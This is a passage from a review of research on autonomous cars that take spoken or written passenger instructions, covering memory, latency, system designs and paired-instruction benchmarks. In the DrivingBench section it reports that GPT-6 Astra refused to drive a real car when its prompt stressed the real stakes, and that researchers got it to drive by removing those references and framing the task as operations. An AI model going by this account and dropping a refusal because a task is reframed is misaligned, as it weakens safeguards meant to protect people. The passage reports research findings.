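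By design, AD-Memo's notes cover about ten seconds and do not store the passenger's instructions. Existing robot memories record plans and completed steps because a household robot, when making tea for example, works through a series of different tasks among objects that mostly stay put. Yan and colleagues argue that on the road, objects come and go within seconds while the task of producing a safe and efficient trajectory stays the same. Their design is reasonable for a car that nobody instructs. But a passenger who asks the car to pass the roadworks and then take the next exit gives it a series of tasks too, so its memory also needs some record of plans and completed steps. Yan and colleagues suggest a separate long-term store for things such as speed limits, which could perhaps hold instructions as well, but they leave it for future work.

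Roy and colleagues' data indicate how long such a store would have to hold an instruction. For 2,161 of the instructions in their dataset, they could find the first matching manoeuvre in the recorded drive. It began a median of 24.6 seconds after the point at which they tested the driving models, and within the models' 5-second planning horizon in only 9.8 per cent of cases. The test point is not the moment when a passenger would have spoken, so these figures don't measure the delay between a request and its execution. They still suggest that a ten-second memory would be too short for many requests.

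Besides storing instructions for longer, the agent would have to know which part of an instruction applies now. Roy and colleagues propose giving each part a status: pending, active, completed or invalidated. If a passenger asks the car to stay behind a bus until the intersection and then move left, the first part is active and the second is pending. At the intersection, the first part is completed and the second becomes active. If roadworks have closed the left lane, the second part is invalidated, and the agent needs to make a new plan or consult the passenger.

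### Speaking first

DriVLMe answered people with simple confirmations or a yes or no, and it never asked for advice when it was stuck. Participants said the simple replies made them doubt whether they could trust it. The researchers suggested that future models should ask people for help in unexpected situations, as the human operators in SDN had done at roadblocks.

Later work has developed parts of this ability separately. In *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people rode as passengers in a virtual car that spoke without prompting. They found it less intrusive when it sometimes waited or stayed silent, depending on the event's importance and what they were doing. For example, if the drop-off point was blocked while a passenger was watching a video, the car waited 20 seconds before mentioning it. But the researchers had recorded the messages and fixed the timing rules in advance,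 and the car spoke only to inform passengers and did not use replies.

*Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (2026) studies an agent that decides at each step whether to ask its remote guide for help and then uses the answer to navigate, but it moves through buildings, not on roads. Among driving models, *Cartender* (2026) learns to reduce the influence of instructions that do not fit the scene, but it never tells the passenger when it has refused one. Each project supplies something that DriVLMe lacked, but none of them combines asking a question, using the answer and replanning a drive on the road.

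### Five seconds per decision

DriVLMe took about 5 seconds for each run from input to output. The researchers called this unacceptable because the next decision was due well before the model finished. They could work around the delay in a simulator, which can pause after each step until the model finishes.

Speed has since improved more than anything else on the paper's list of problems. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) cut the inference time of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, from 717 to 151 milliseconds on a single graphics processor, with little change in accuracy. Much of the saving came from reusing earlier results for three of the four frames in each window of video, which the model had already processed at the previous step. FlashDrive also used a small model to draft the reasoning text for the large one to check, and it skipped some intermediate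 calculations of the trajectory. DriVLMe's developers had suggested another remedy, distillation, in which a fast model learns to imitate a slower one. *RT-VLA* (2026) applied it to SimLingo, and in one example the new model had finished its route while SimLingo was still changing lanes.

Models that reason at length remain slow. *FactorDrive* (2026) averaged 3.46 seconds per inference on an H100, a powerful data-centre processor. General-purpose models are slower still. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four of them drive a real Toyota Corolla round a 127-metre course of cones. The median time from a model's previous tool call to its next driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, taking almost five minutes to reach the finishing area on its second attempt.

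Another solution is to pair a slow model with a fast one. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) attaches a small action network to a language model of DriVLMe's size. The small network computes a new trajectory at every simulation step, using the large model's latest stored results. *AutoMoT* (2026) uses a similar split and produces an action every 37 milliseconds.

Such a figure is the steering delay, and the delay in responding to words is probably longer. If the slow part of the system interprets the passenger's sentence, the fast part will keep following the old plan until the interpretation is ready. To show that a car can take corrections in time, a developer would have to measure the delay from the end of the sentence to the first change in the trajectory.

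## What other ways are there to turn an instruction into driving?

DriVLMe's language model chooses one of eight actions and names a destination, and conventional software does the rest. Other researchers have given the language model a smaller or larger share of the driving. To carry out a request such as "pull over behind that van", a car has to identify the van, find room behind it, move to the edge of the road and stop, and systems differ in how many of these steps the language model handles.

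| Design | What the language model outputs | What computes the trajectory | Where someone could catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language sets parameters | A lower target speed, or the name of a ready-made manoeuvre such as "stop" | Conventional driving software | In the command, before the software runs it |
| Language schedules planners | A script, such as "brake, move right when there is a gap, then brake to a stop" | A separate motion planner for each manoeuvre | In the script, and again in each trajectory |
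| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | A trajectory, sometimes after some text about the scene | The model itself | In the text, if there is any, or in the finished trajectory |

### Setting the parameters of a conventional system

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, connected GPT-4 to a real car that runs Autoware, an open-source driving system. Their software, Talk2Drive, transcribes a spoken command and sends it to GPT-4 over the internet, along with a few worked examples and short sentences about conditions such as the speed of the vehicle ahead, the speed limit and the weather. GPT-4 returns a short program that changes Autoware's settings, which in the paper's example are the target speed and two values that determine how far ahead on its path the car aims when it steers. Autoware then drives as usual with the new settings.

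Talk2Drive checks each program before running it. It ignores a program with an invalid format and blocks values that would be unsafe at that moment, such as a target above the speed limit. The program is a few lines of readable text, so an engineer can see afterwards what GPT-4 changed.

These settings suit requests about driving style, including hints such as "I feel a bit motion-sick right now". They are a poor fit for the van because no setting specifies a place. The published code, which Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) later tested in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, also offers ready-made manoeuvres such as a stop or a lane change to the right. The language model could choose "stop", but that command doesn't tell the car to stop behind the van.

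Cui and colleagues tried out the system in a Lexus. They ran the highway and intersection trials at a proving ground in Indiana, a former airport runway according to Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows*. The parking trials took place in a stadium car park. Participants sat in the driver's seat and could take over at any time. They did not know whether Talk2Drive or a simpler program, which reacted only to keywords such as "accelerate" and "left", was handling their commands. The table gives the percentage of trials in which they took over, first with the keyword program and then with Talk2Drive:

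| Setting | Direct commands | Strong hints | Mild hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 33 → 7 | 63 → 20 | 77 → 31 |
| Intersection | 33 → 11 | 71 → 29 | 48 → 21 |
| Car park | 7 → 0 | 20 → 0 | 67 → 24 |

Cui and colleagues put the overall reduction in the takeover rate at 75.9 per cent but do not explain the calculation. If all nine conditions count equally, the average rate falls by 66 per cent. Both reductions are large, and the rate fell even for direct commands, which a keyword program ought to handle fairly well. However, participants took over when they found the driving unsatisfactory, so the rate mainly measures their satisfaction rather than safety. When the car did not yield at the intersection, its time to a possible collision was 0.94 seconds, below the researchers' safety threshold of 1.5 seconds. Human drivers also fell below the threshold, averaging 1.14 seconds in the same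 manoeuvre.

The paper does not give the number of drivers. It reports that 28.6 per cent were women and 61.4 per cent were men, which does not add up to 100. Since 28.6 per cent is two in seven, there may have been as few as seven drivers. A separate test in the car park, with three drivers, added a memory of each person's earlier commands and feedback. Their takeover rates fell from 14, 23 and 29 per cent to 7, 8 and 18 per cent. Autoware's *Driving by Conversation* reports a reduction in takeover rate of up to 76.9 per cent for a later system, which runs a vision-language model in the car and so can use camera images without an internet connection.

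Feakins and colleagues ran the published code on a laptop with four language models and read 30 commands aloud to each. In one run, the speech recogniser returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 output a command to change to the left lane. Checks on format and speed would probably miss this, because a left lane change is a valid command. Three of the models averaged 1.8 to 3.7 seconds from speech to command. The fourth, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, reasons before it answers and once took 105 seconds. Thirty commands are too few to show how often such failures would happen on the road.

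### Scheduling motion planners

In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a language model selects which manoeuvres to make and in what order, and separate motion planners determine how to make them. There is one planner for each of five basic manoeuvres: keep the lane, change lane to the left, change lane to the right, accelerate and brake.

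The language model receives the passenger's words and a written description of the traffic. It works out which manoeuvres the request needs and writes a script for the car's software to run. The script contains triggers, which are conditions for switching from one planner to the next. For the van, it might work like this:

1. Keep the lane until the van is 50 metres ahead, then brake.
2. When there is a gap of more than 20 metres on the right, change lane to the right.
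3. When the lane change is complete, brake to a stop short of the van.

The software checks the triggers against live sensor data. If another car fills the gap on the right, the second trigger does not fire and the car stays in its lane. The language model does not have to run again, because its script already covers this case. Liu and colleagues contrast this with consulting a language model throughout the drive, which takes more computing time and can lead to incoherent decisions, such as needless lane changes.

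Each planner uses model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of how the car moves to search for the best trajectory over a short period ahead. The car follows only the beginning of that trajectory before the planner computes a new one from the latest positions of nearby objects. Sensors provide those positions, and a detailed map provides the road layout. The planners do not rely on the written description because it is too coarse for steering a car through traffic.

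Liu and colleagues also state the goal formally. The language model turns an instruction into a sequence of manoeuvres c₁, …, cₘ, and the system earns a reward each time it completes the next one. It should earn as much as possible within a time limit, subject to the condition

P(sₜ ∈ S_safe for every t) ≥ 1 − ε

Here sₜ is the state of the car and its surroundings at time t, S_safe is the set of acceptable states, and ε is the risk the designers will tolerate. The researchers consider this problem too hard to solve directly, so they divide it between the language model and the planners. The formula therefore describes the system's goal, and only tests can show how close the system comes to meeting it.

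For those tests, they built a benchmark called POINT, which pairs 1,050 instructions with scenes in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. They collected some instructions from people and generated more with commercial language models told to write conversationally and avoid stating the intention outright. They then screened every pair by hand. About 70 per cent of the instructions call for risky sideways movements, such as changing lanes, overtaking or pulling over. The tests are closed-loop, meaning that each driving decision affects the situation the simulated car faces next.

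| Method | Instructions carried out (%) | Scenes without a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner scheduling | 84 | 99 |
| DiLu++ (consults the language model repeatedly) | 51 | 92 |
| Diffusion-ES (language model adjusts the goals of a trajectory generator) | 28 | 82 |
| Lane-keeping planner alone | 17 | 97 |
| Replay of the recorded human drive | – | 86 |

The paper describes the advantage over the two other instruction-following methods as 64 to 200 per cent, which is 33 and 56 percentage points in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues devised one of the comparison methods, DiLu++, themselves by extending an earlier system. Diffusion-ES satisfied 28 per cent of the instructions, which looks weak given that the lane-keeping planner satisfied 17 per cent without any scheduling.

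Even the replayed human drives had a collision in 14 per cent of scenes, probably because the simulated traffic did not always move as the real traffic had. The 99 per cent figure therefore shows that the system avoided collisions in this simulator, but it cannot be used as an estimate for real streets.

All the language-based methods used the same model and the same sequence of manoeuvres for each instruction, so the comparison mainly measures how well each method carried out a plan. In a separate test of understanding, the model identified the passenger's intention in 86 per cent of cases with the written traffic description and 78 per cent without it. If the 84 per cent leaves out misunderstood requests, the share of all requests that were both understood and carried out would be nearer 72 per cent.

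Liu and colleagues also added delays to the language model's decisions. As the delay grew, the car carried out fewer instructions, but its safety scores stayed about the same. The planners keep the car in its lane and away from other vehicles until the script arrives. A late script might make the car miss its chance to stop behind the van, but should not make it hit the van.

### From images and words to a trajectory

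A VLA doesn't need a written description of the van, because it receives the camera images along with the instruction. *LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is an early model of this kind that drives in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. It uses four cameras and a laser scanner. One network turns each moment's sensor data into 406 tokens, the units that a language model processes, and another compresses these to four so the model can take in a longer stretch of the drive. A language model with 7 billion parameters then outputs the car's next positions, which simple controllers follow, and a flag for whether the instruction is complete.

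To train LMDrive, the researchers recorded a rule-based program driving in the simulator with access to the exact state of everything around it. They cut the recordings into 64,000 clips of 2 to 20 seconds and gave each an instruction that matched what the car had done, such as "turn left" if it had turned left. They used ChatGPT to write eight wordings for each type of instruction. During training, they left the language model unchanged and adjusted only the parts that connect it to the sensors and to the output.

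*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in this kind of labelling. If the instruction always matches what a good driver would have done, a model can learn to predict the movement from the images alone and ignore the words. The paper therefore pairs each scene with several instructions that require different movements, a method it calls Action Dreaming. Software takes a saved moment from a simulated drive and computes what would happen if the car sped up, slowed down, changed lanes or drove towards a particular object. One moment behind a van could yield examples of braking, moving into the parking lane and driving into the van. The images are the same in all three, so the model can identify the correct trajectory only by using the words.

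The software computes these alternatives with a simple model of a car's motion, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. It also checks for collisions and labels each alternative safe or unsafe. A switch in the input determines whether SimLingo should follow every instruction or reject unsafe ones. The training examples were half alternatives and half ordinary expert driving.

SimLingo uses only a front camera and a model with about 1 billion parameters. It first writes a short comment on what the car should do and why, then outputs two sets of points. One set gives the car's path at one-metre intervals. The other gives its position every quarter of a second, which a controller uses to derive the speed. Separating path from speed improved the steering, partly because the model still learns a path from examples where the car is stationary.

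In an open-loop test in a town left out of the dreaming data used for training, SimLingo predicted a suitable trajectory for 73 per cent of instructions. A version trained only on CARLA's standard commands did so for less than 30 per cent. In one example, the same instruction to turn left produced a turn when the car was just before a junction, but a move into the left lane when it was on a wide road far from one. The extra training did not harm ordinary driving. In closed-loop tests, the full model scored 85.07 out of 100 and a smaller version with no language ability scored 85.94. The written comments did not clearly improve driving either.

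NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, is about ten times as large as SimLingo and learns from recordings of real drives. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* lists text-guided trajectory planning among the model's new features. The model receives video from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), it first writes a passage that links a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down because a van is blocking part of the lane. A second network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory by refining random numbers in several steps into values for acceleration and curvature. NVIDIA gives the result as 64 points that cover the next 6.4 seconds.

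The two parts have different training objectives. For the text, the model minimises

L_CE = −(1/T) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where x is the input and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the reference text. The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to each correct token, given the ones before it. For the trajectory, it minimises

L_FM = E‖v(zₜ, t; h) − vₜ*‖²

where zₜ is a partly refined trajectory, v is the change that the action expert proposes, vₜ* is the correct change, and h is the language model's internal representation of the images and text. Neither formula directly rewards agreement between the text and the trajectory. The model could write that it will stop behind the van and then drive past it. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 has the same structure as its predecessor, Alpamayo R1, but NVIDIA added reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs,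 to bring the text and the trajectory into line.

### Short labels in place of long reasoning

*OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that writing the text took up 78.5 per cent of Alpamayo R1's total computing time. Zheng, Huang and colleagues argue in *DriveMA* (2026) that most of this text is unnecessary. Good examples of written reasoning are expensive to collect and hard to check, and small models struggle to write long explanations and then draw the right decision from them.

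DriveMA instead outputs a single label for the next few seconds, with one part for speed and one for sideways movement, and then the trajectory. For the van, the label might combine slowing down with moving right. Software can derive the correct label from any recorded drive by applying fixed rules to the car's motion, so nobody has to write it. The same rules make the model's own output checkable. During training, software converts the predicted trajectory back into a label and rewards the model if it matches the one that the model gave first:

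R_cons = S(Φ(τ), m)

Here m is the label, τ is the trajectory, Φ is the set of rules and S measures how well the two labels agree. A separate reward compares the label with what the human driver did, because otherwise a model could receive the full reward for consistently carrying out a bad decision.

Zheng and colleagues trained versions of the same model with different kinds of intermediate text and measured the distance between the predicted and recorded positions after five seconds. For the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, the average error was 4.02 metres without text, 3.88 with structured reasoning and 3.62 with a short label. At 9 billion parameters, the label was only one centimetre more accurate than structured reasoning. When the researchers supplied the correct text instead of letting the models write it, structured reasoning gave slightly better results than labels in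 the two larger models. The longer text can evidently carry more useful information, but the models were not good enough at writing it. Labels are therefore most useful for small models that must respond quickly.

Another way is to divide the five seconds into shorter steps and label each one. When this was tried with one-second steps, the number of different speed patterns in the training data rose from 4 to 221, and the models predicted them less reliably.

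DriveMA's labels record the model's own decisions, and the experiments did not include passengers' requests. Software could still compare a label with a passenger's correction before the car moves. If the passenger asked to pull over, for example, a label indicating acceleration would reveal an error. But the label cannot express a location such as "behind that van", so this check would not detect that the car was about to stop in front of the van.

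### What each design gains and loses

VLAs have the clearest advantage in visual detail. A written description of the scene includes only what the perception software has recognised and the format has room for. If it records "a vehicle, 30 metres ahead on the right", the language model can't determine whether that is the van or the car parked behind it. A VLA can use the vehicle's shape, colour or flashing hazard lights. Liu and colleagues accept that their system loses such information and plan to add a model that can process images. Their simulator does not produce camera views, so it could not be used to test a VLA in the same scenes.

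All the designs accept freely worded instructions, but they differ in what the car can do in response. Talk2Drive can react to a vague remark about being late, but only by changing a few settings or running a ready-made manoeuvre. Scheduling allows far more, because a script can combine five manoeuvres in any order and with many conditions. It still cannot reverse the car out of a blocked street unless someone adds a planner for that. A VLA can in principle output any trajectory, including one that passes a fallen tree with two wheels on the verge, but it is likely to do this well only if its training included something similar.

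Greater freedom makes errors harder to trace. Suppose the car stops in front of the van. With a script, an engineer can find out whether the language model misunderstood the request, wrote the wrong trigger or relied on a description that put the van in the wrong place. With a VLA, the engineer has the trajectory and perhaps some text, which may not give the real reason for the movement. Software can check any trajectory for collisions before the car follows it, but stopping in front of the van would pass that check because it is safe, even though the passenger asked for something else. To catch this mistake, the software needs a record of the request that it can compare with the planned movement, which a script provides and a label provides only in part.

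### Words about events during the drive

LMDrive most directly tests the use of language about events that arise mid-drive. In one version of its benchmark, the model receives notices of adverse events, such as a warning about pedestrians ahead. With these notices, the best-performing model's collisions with vehicles fell from 0.33 to 0.17 per kilometre, and its collisions with fixed objects fell from 0.50 to 0.31. Red-light violations fell from 0.92 to 0.50, but the car got stuck slightly more often.

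The benchmark generates these notices automatically, so they don't have the delays or mistakes of a passenger's warnings. Some also state that the light ahead is red, which makes the drop in violations less surprising. The model also drove poorly to begin with, completing less than half of each long route on average. The result shows that a warning in words can change a VLA's driving in time to prevent some violations, at least when the warning is prompt and correct. It is weaker evidence that warnings would help a competent driving agent, which would have noticed many of these hazards already.

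The other tests resemble a sudden change less closely. Talk2Drive's participants gave commands from inside a moving car, but mostly about speed, lanes and parking. In POINT, traffic changes while a script runs, but POINT does not measure what happens when a passenger changes their mind halfway through. SimLingo followed a set route in its closed-loop tests, and its test of free instructions was open-loop.

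In *DrivingBench*, general-purpose models drove a real Toyota round a course of cones. Ramabadran and colleagues gave the models nearly all their instructions in a prompt before the start. Apart from fixed messages between attempts, they sent only "Continue" once and "Stop" to end one model's attempts. When the car left the course or was about to hit something, the person in the driver's seat braked instead of correcting the model in words. All ten failed attempts ended this way.

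Among other advice, the prompt warned that the car was wider than it might seem from the camera images. Grok 4.6 still drove into a gate of cones on its first attempt, and afterwards wrote that the car was wider than it looked. A general warning at the start evidently does not ensure that a model will apply it at the right moment, which is one reason to want corrections during the drive.

The wording of the prompt also affected whether a model would drive. During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused when the prompt or the tools emphasised that the car was real. When the researchers added that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake and that there had been more than ten earlier runs, the model refused even sooner. It drove consistently only after they cut most references to the physical stakes and described the task as a series of operations. They did not run controlled comparisons of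 the wordings, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

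## Does changing the words change what the car does?

Suppose a passenger says "go round it on the left" and the car passes a fallen tree safely on the left. This doesn't show that the words changed what the car did, because if there was more room on the left, it would probably have gone that way anyway. To find out whether the words made a difference, someone would have to put the same car in front of the same tree, with both sides passable, and ask it to go right.

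Ordinary driving scores measure whether a model finishes its route without collisions or traffic offences. A car can do that whatever its passenger says, so these scores don't show whether changing the words changes what the car does.

### One starting scene, two opposite instructions

In the closed-loop Language2Drive benchmark, You et al. start two runs from the same scene, with the same traffic, sensor history and random seed, and change only the instruction. At one junction, the passenger asks the car to turn left in the first run and to go straight on in the second. On another road, the instruction is either to pass a slow truck or to stay behind it. Other pairs name two neighbouring parking spaces, or the same two stops in opposite orders. The researchers chose safe, legal and physically possible instructions, apart from six deliberately unsafe requests that they score separately. The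 model never receives the route or destination for an instruction, so it has to choose between the two behaviours from the words alone.

The CARLA simulator is used for 64 pairs of instructions. Each instruction has three wordings with the same meaning, so every model drives 384 times. The pairs are split equally into four groups: single manoeuvres, rules to keep for a stretch of road, named places, and programs with several steps. Another 30 pairs, with one wording per instruction, use scenes reconstructed from recordings of real roads. To check that these 30 were feasible, a program with full access to the simulation carried out both instructions in each pair three times.

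Software judges each run from the car's actual movements. For a left turn, the car must enter the left-hand exit. To park in space B204, it normally has to fit inside the space to within 20 centimetres, point within 15 degrees of the right direction and stay almost still for three seconds. It must also avoid collisions, stay on the road and finish in time. A run fails if it also meets the conditions for the opposite instruction.

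You and colleagues calculate two main scores. The strict instruction success rate (SISR) measures individual success, and counterfactual paired success (CFPS) measures success on both instructions of a pair. If s₀ and s₁ are 1 when the car carries out the first and second instruction, and 0 when it does not, then

SISR = 100 × average of (s₀ + s₁) / 2

CFPS = 100 × average of (s₀ × s₁)

If a test has ten pairs of runs, each with an instruction to turn left in one run and to go straight on in the other, a car that always turns left succeeds in ten of the 20 runs. Its SISR is 50, but its CFPS is 0. A car that followed both instructions in four pairs and turned left in both runs of the other six would have an SISR of 70 and a CFPS of 40. The gap between the two scores is always half the percentage of pairs in which exactly one run succeeded, which is half of 60 for the second car.

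A paired success is strong evidence that the words mattered, but not proof. A car that ignored its passenger and chose its direction by coin toss at every junction would succeed on both instructions in about a quarter of these pairs. Using the same random seed for both runs should prevent this by making the car choose the same direction each time, but You et al. point out that the seed may not control every source of randomness in a model.

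### The results

The table gives percentages for the main models. The safety column shows the share of runs in reconstructed scenes in which the car stayed on the road and hit nothing.

| Model | CARLA: individual | CARLA: paired | Reconstructed: individual | Reconstructed: paired | Reconstructed: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.24 | 0.00 | – | – | – |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.07 | 1.04 | 11.67 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
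| SimLingo | 7.81 | 1.04 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 68.33 |
| Qwen-Drive | 1.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 43.33 |
| OneVL | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 43.33 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 30.00 |
| Alpamayo2-Super | – | – | 13.33 | 0.00 | 93.33 |
| AutoVLA | – | – | 1.67 | 0.00 | 41.67 |
| ReCogDrive | – | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 33.33 |

In CARLA, the six models succeeded in 118 of 2,304 runs. In 110 of those successes (93.2 per cent), the model failed the paired run, which gave a different instruction. The other eight successes form four pairs. At each of two junctions, SimLingo turned left when asked to and went straight on when asked to. Alpamayo 1.5 passed a slow vehicle or stayed behind it as asked, and also succeeded in both runs of a pair about keeping to a lane.

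The reconstructed scenes show that a model can drive safely without following instructions. Alpamayo 1.5 had a perfect safety record and covered an average of 97 per cent of the testers' path for each instruction, yet it never followed both instructions in a pair. In one scene, the instructions were to stay in the lane or move to the lane on the left. The model failed to change lane but scored full marks for progress in both runs, because the measure counts any position within 5 metres of the path, which is more than the width of a lane. SimLingo completed the only pair, driving at 3 to 7 kilometres an hour in one run and 8 to 12 in the other, but it crashed or left the road in almost a third of its runs.

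### Ignored words or failed manoeuvres?

The 93.2 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the six models failed in 95 per cent of their runs. If their few successes were distributed at random, about 95 per cent would lack a counterpart whether or not the words had any effect. A car that correctly interprets "park in B204" but then clips a pillar gets the same score as one that ignored the instruction. You et al. accept that a missing counterpart does not reveal the cause.

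Their open-loop tests separate these explanations better, because the model only has to propose a trajectory, not carry it out. One test uses 241 pairs of instructions for scenes recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company. Each pair contrasts going slower with keeping a normal speed, or stopping with going. DriveMA, the model that labels its decisions before planning, succeeded on 38.4 per cent of individual instructions. If its successes had been spread randomly, it would have got both instructions right in about 15 per cent of the pairs. It did so in 1.2 per cent, and got exactly one right in roughly three quarters. A model that plans much the same movement whatever the passenger says would produce this pattern.

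The distances between the trajectories support the same conclusion. In a larger set of 441 pairs from these recordings, the two reference trajectories in a pair were almost 4 metres apart on average, but the trajectories that four models proposed for the two instructions were only 18 to 36 centimetres apart. Results varied more in the closed-loop runs in reconstructed scenes, where opposite instructions typically separated Alpamayo 1.5's two paths by 15 centimetres and SimLingo's by 2.6 metres. SimLingo therefore often changed its driving in response to the words, even though it seldom completed what it was told to do.

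Strict scoring accounts for some of the failures. One pair in the reconstructed scenes requires a speed of 19.25 to 20.75 kilometres an hour in one run and 21.25 to 22.75 in the other, a difference that few passengers would notice. Of the 30 pairs, 21 concern speed, and 23 give the car only 5.3 seconds to comply after the instruction. The researchers also applied looser rules, which allow faults such as an imprecise parking position. Under these rules, SimLingo's paired score in CARLA rose from 1 to 36 per cent, while Alpamayo 1.5's paired score in the reconstructed scenes stayed at zero. But the looser rules do not always require the car to avoid the opposite behaviour, so one movement may satisfy both instructions in a pair.

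Another fair objection is that most of the models were never trained for such tasks. OneVL and Qwen-Drive learned from recordings of real roads, and 24 of the 64 simulated pairs take place in an underground car park that the researchers built for the benchmark. LMDrive and SimLingo had learned to follow instructions in CARLA, and they produced 77 of the 118 successes there. The results show what a passenger could expect from these models now, but the same designs might score considerably higher with better training.

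The testers also had to build adapters to connect several models to the simulator. An adapter may supply different camera views from those the model trained on, convert a sentence into the kind of command the model expects, or turn the model's output into steering. In an open-loop test on another dataset (NAVSIM), Qwen-Drive and ReCogDrive needed a navigation command as well as the sentence. The testers set this command to neutral or straight on for every instruction, so it could conflict with a request to turn. Each score therefore depends on both the model and its adapter, and a model's developers might have scored higher with their own software.

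### Training that makes the words unnecessary

SimLingo's developers introduced Action Dreaming because a model can ignore instructions that always match good driving. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, prove a version of this for a model that states a decision, such as "slow down", and then plans a trajectory. A planner P that learns only from expert drives minimises

J(P) = average of ℓ(P(x, c(x)), a(x))

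Here x is the scene, a(x) is the trajectory the expert drove, c(x) is the decision read from that trajectory, and ℓ measures the error. Each scene has only one expert trajectory, so the scene determines the decision. For every planner that uses the decision, there is another that ignores it and has exactly the same error. This kind of training doesn't require the planner to act on the words, and it includes no examples of what to do if the decision changes while the scene stays the same.

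Existing models behave much as one would expect from the proof. MindDrive outputs one of seven speed decisions, each linked to its own candidate trajectory. Zhang and colleagues sorted decisions and trajectories into four types: stop, slow down, keep speed and accelerate. In closed-loop driving, the decision MindDrive output contradicted its planned trajectory at 83.5 per cent of logged moments. In a separate check on recorded scenes, all seven candidate trajectories were of the same type 86 per cent of the time, and in those cases choosing a different word could hardly change what the car did.

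The same researchers also took moments from SimLingo's drives, replaced the comment it had written about its next action, and let it plan again. The new trajectory matched the decision in the new comment in only 32 per cent of cases on average, and in 13 per cent for "slow down". When they instead gave SimLingo an explicit instruction to stop, slow down or speed up, it complied in 94 to 100 per cent of cases. Action Dreaming had trained SimLingo to follow such instructions, but it had no comparable training on its own comments. This suggests that the training examples determine whether words affect the trajectory, and that a model that can put a decision into words may not act on it.

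SimLingo complied almost perfectly here but scored 7.8 per cent in Language2Drive, which tested a longer and more complex task. The intervention tested one plan, for the next few seconds, after a simple request about speed. In Language2Drive, the car had to find the right exit or parking space and keep following the instruction through many successive plans until it had finished.

Zhang and colleagues built their own model, also called Commit2Drive, to make the plan match the decision. For each moment in the training data, software keeps the expert's path but recalculates the speed for the other possible decisions, and discards any version that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. On average, 2.7 decisions remain per moment, each with its own trajectory. When a decision was forced on the finished model, its trajectory followed that decision at least 99 per cent of the time. In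 a version trained without the extra examples, the trajectory followed every forced decision in only 32 per cent of scenes.

The researchers tested only decisions about speed, which came from the model itself or from simple rules, never from a passenger. Even when the plan matches the words, the car's movement may not. In closed-loop driving, Commit2Drive's planned trajectory contradicted its stated decision only 1.8 per cent of the time, but the car's movement over the next 2.5 seconds contradicted it 52.4 per cent of the time. The car replans continually, and each new plan can undo the last.

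### The same request in other words

In Language2Drive, no model succeeded on both instructions in a pair of opposites under all three wordings. At one junction, SimLingo succeeded after "Turn left at this intersection" but broke a safety condition after "At this intersection, go left". Of the 15 instructions in CARLA that it carried out at least once, it failed on nine under another wording. LMDrive was more consistent, carrying out 14 instructions under every wording. However, it never carried out the opposite of any of them, so its consistency may come from a way of driving that happened to suit those instructions.

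Wording may not be the only cause of such changes, because each model drove each case only once. When Zhang and colleagues ran MindDrive twice on the same 219 routes, its score differed on 70 of them.

In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) studied wording more closely. They replayed CARLA routes with the same weather, traffic and random seed but altered the instructions. "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" might become "Just up ahead, take a left", or the vaguer "Make a turn up ahead". Other versions had typing errors or odd capitals, and some contradicted the route, such as "Ignore the navigation and turn right". They tested LMDrive and BEVDriver, which converts camera and laser-scanner data into an overhead view for its language model. The table shows the two systems' driving scores out of 100.

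| Instructions | LMDrive, short routes | LMDrive, long routes | BEVDriver, short routes | BEVDriver, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 35.6 | 70.2 | 48.9 |
| Reworded | 55.5 | 40.8 | 61.2 | 43.3 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 28.5 | 60.4 | 31.3 |
| With errors | 56.0 | 45.1 | 69.7 | 42.8 |
| Contradictory | 36.8 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 34.7 |

On short routes, harmless rewording lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points. On long routes, rewording and even typing errors raised it. LMDrive's score on the long routes was already low, so small changes in its movements may have carried it past a place where it usually failed. It is unlikely to understand misspelt instructions better. When the researchers had GPT-4o write the altered instructions, rewording again helped on long routes, but typing errors lowered the score by 5 points instead of raising it by 9. Small changes to an instruction can evidently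 alter a drive in ways that have little to do with the instruction's meaning.

The large drop in driving score on short routes with contradictory instructions is some evidence that the words influenced the steering. Hamid and colleagues treat the drop as a weakness, since the words diverted the car from its intended route. But these instructions replaced the originals, so the models had no correct instruction to fall back on. A car that turned right as instructed would lose points, while one that ignored the words might keep them. The drop doesn't show that the cars turned right as instructed, because the driving score doesn't distinguish that from getting lost.

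Safety scores can mislead in a similar way. With vague instructions on long routes, BEVDriver's score for avoiding collisions and offences rose from 0.82 to 0.95, largely because it covered 32 per cent of the route on average instead of 60.

### Instructions added to real drives

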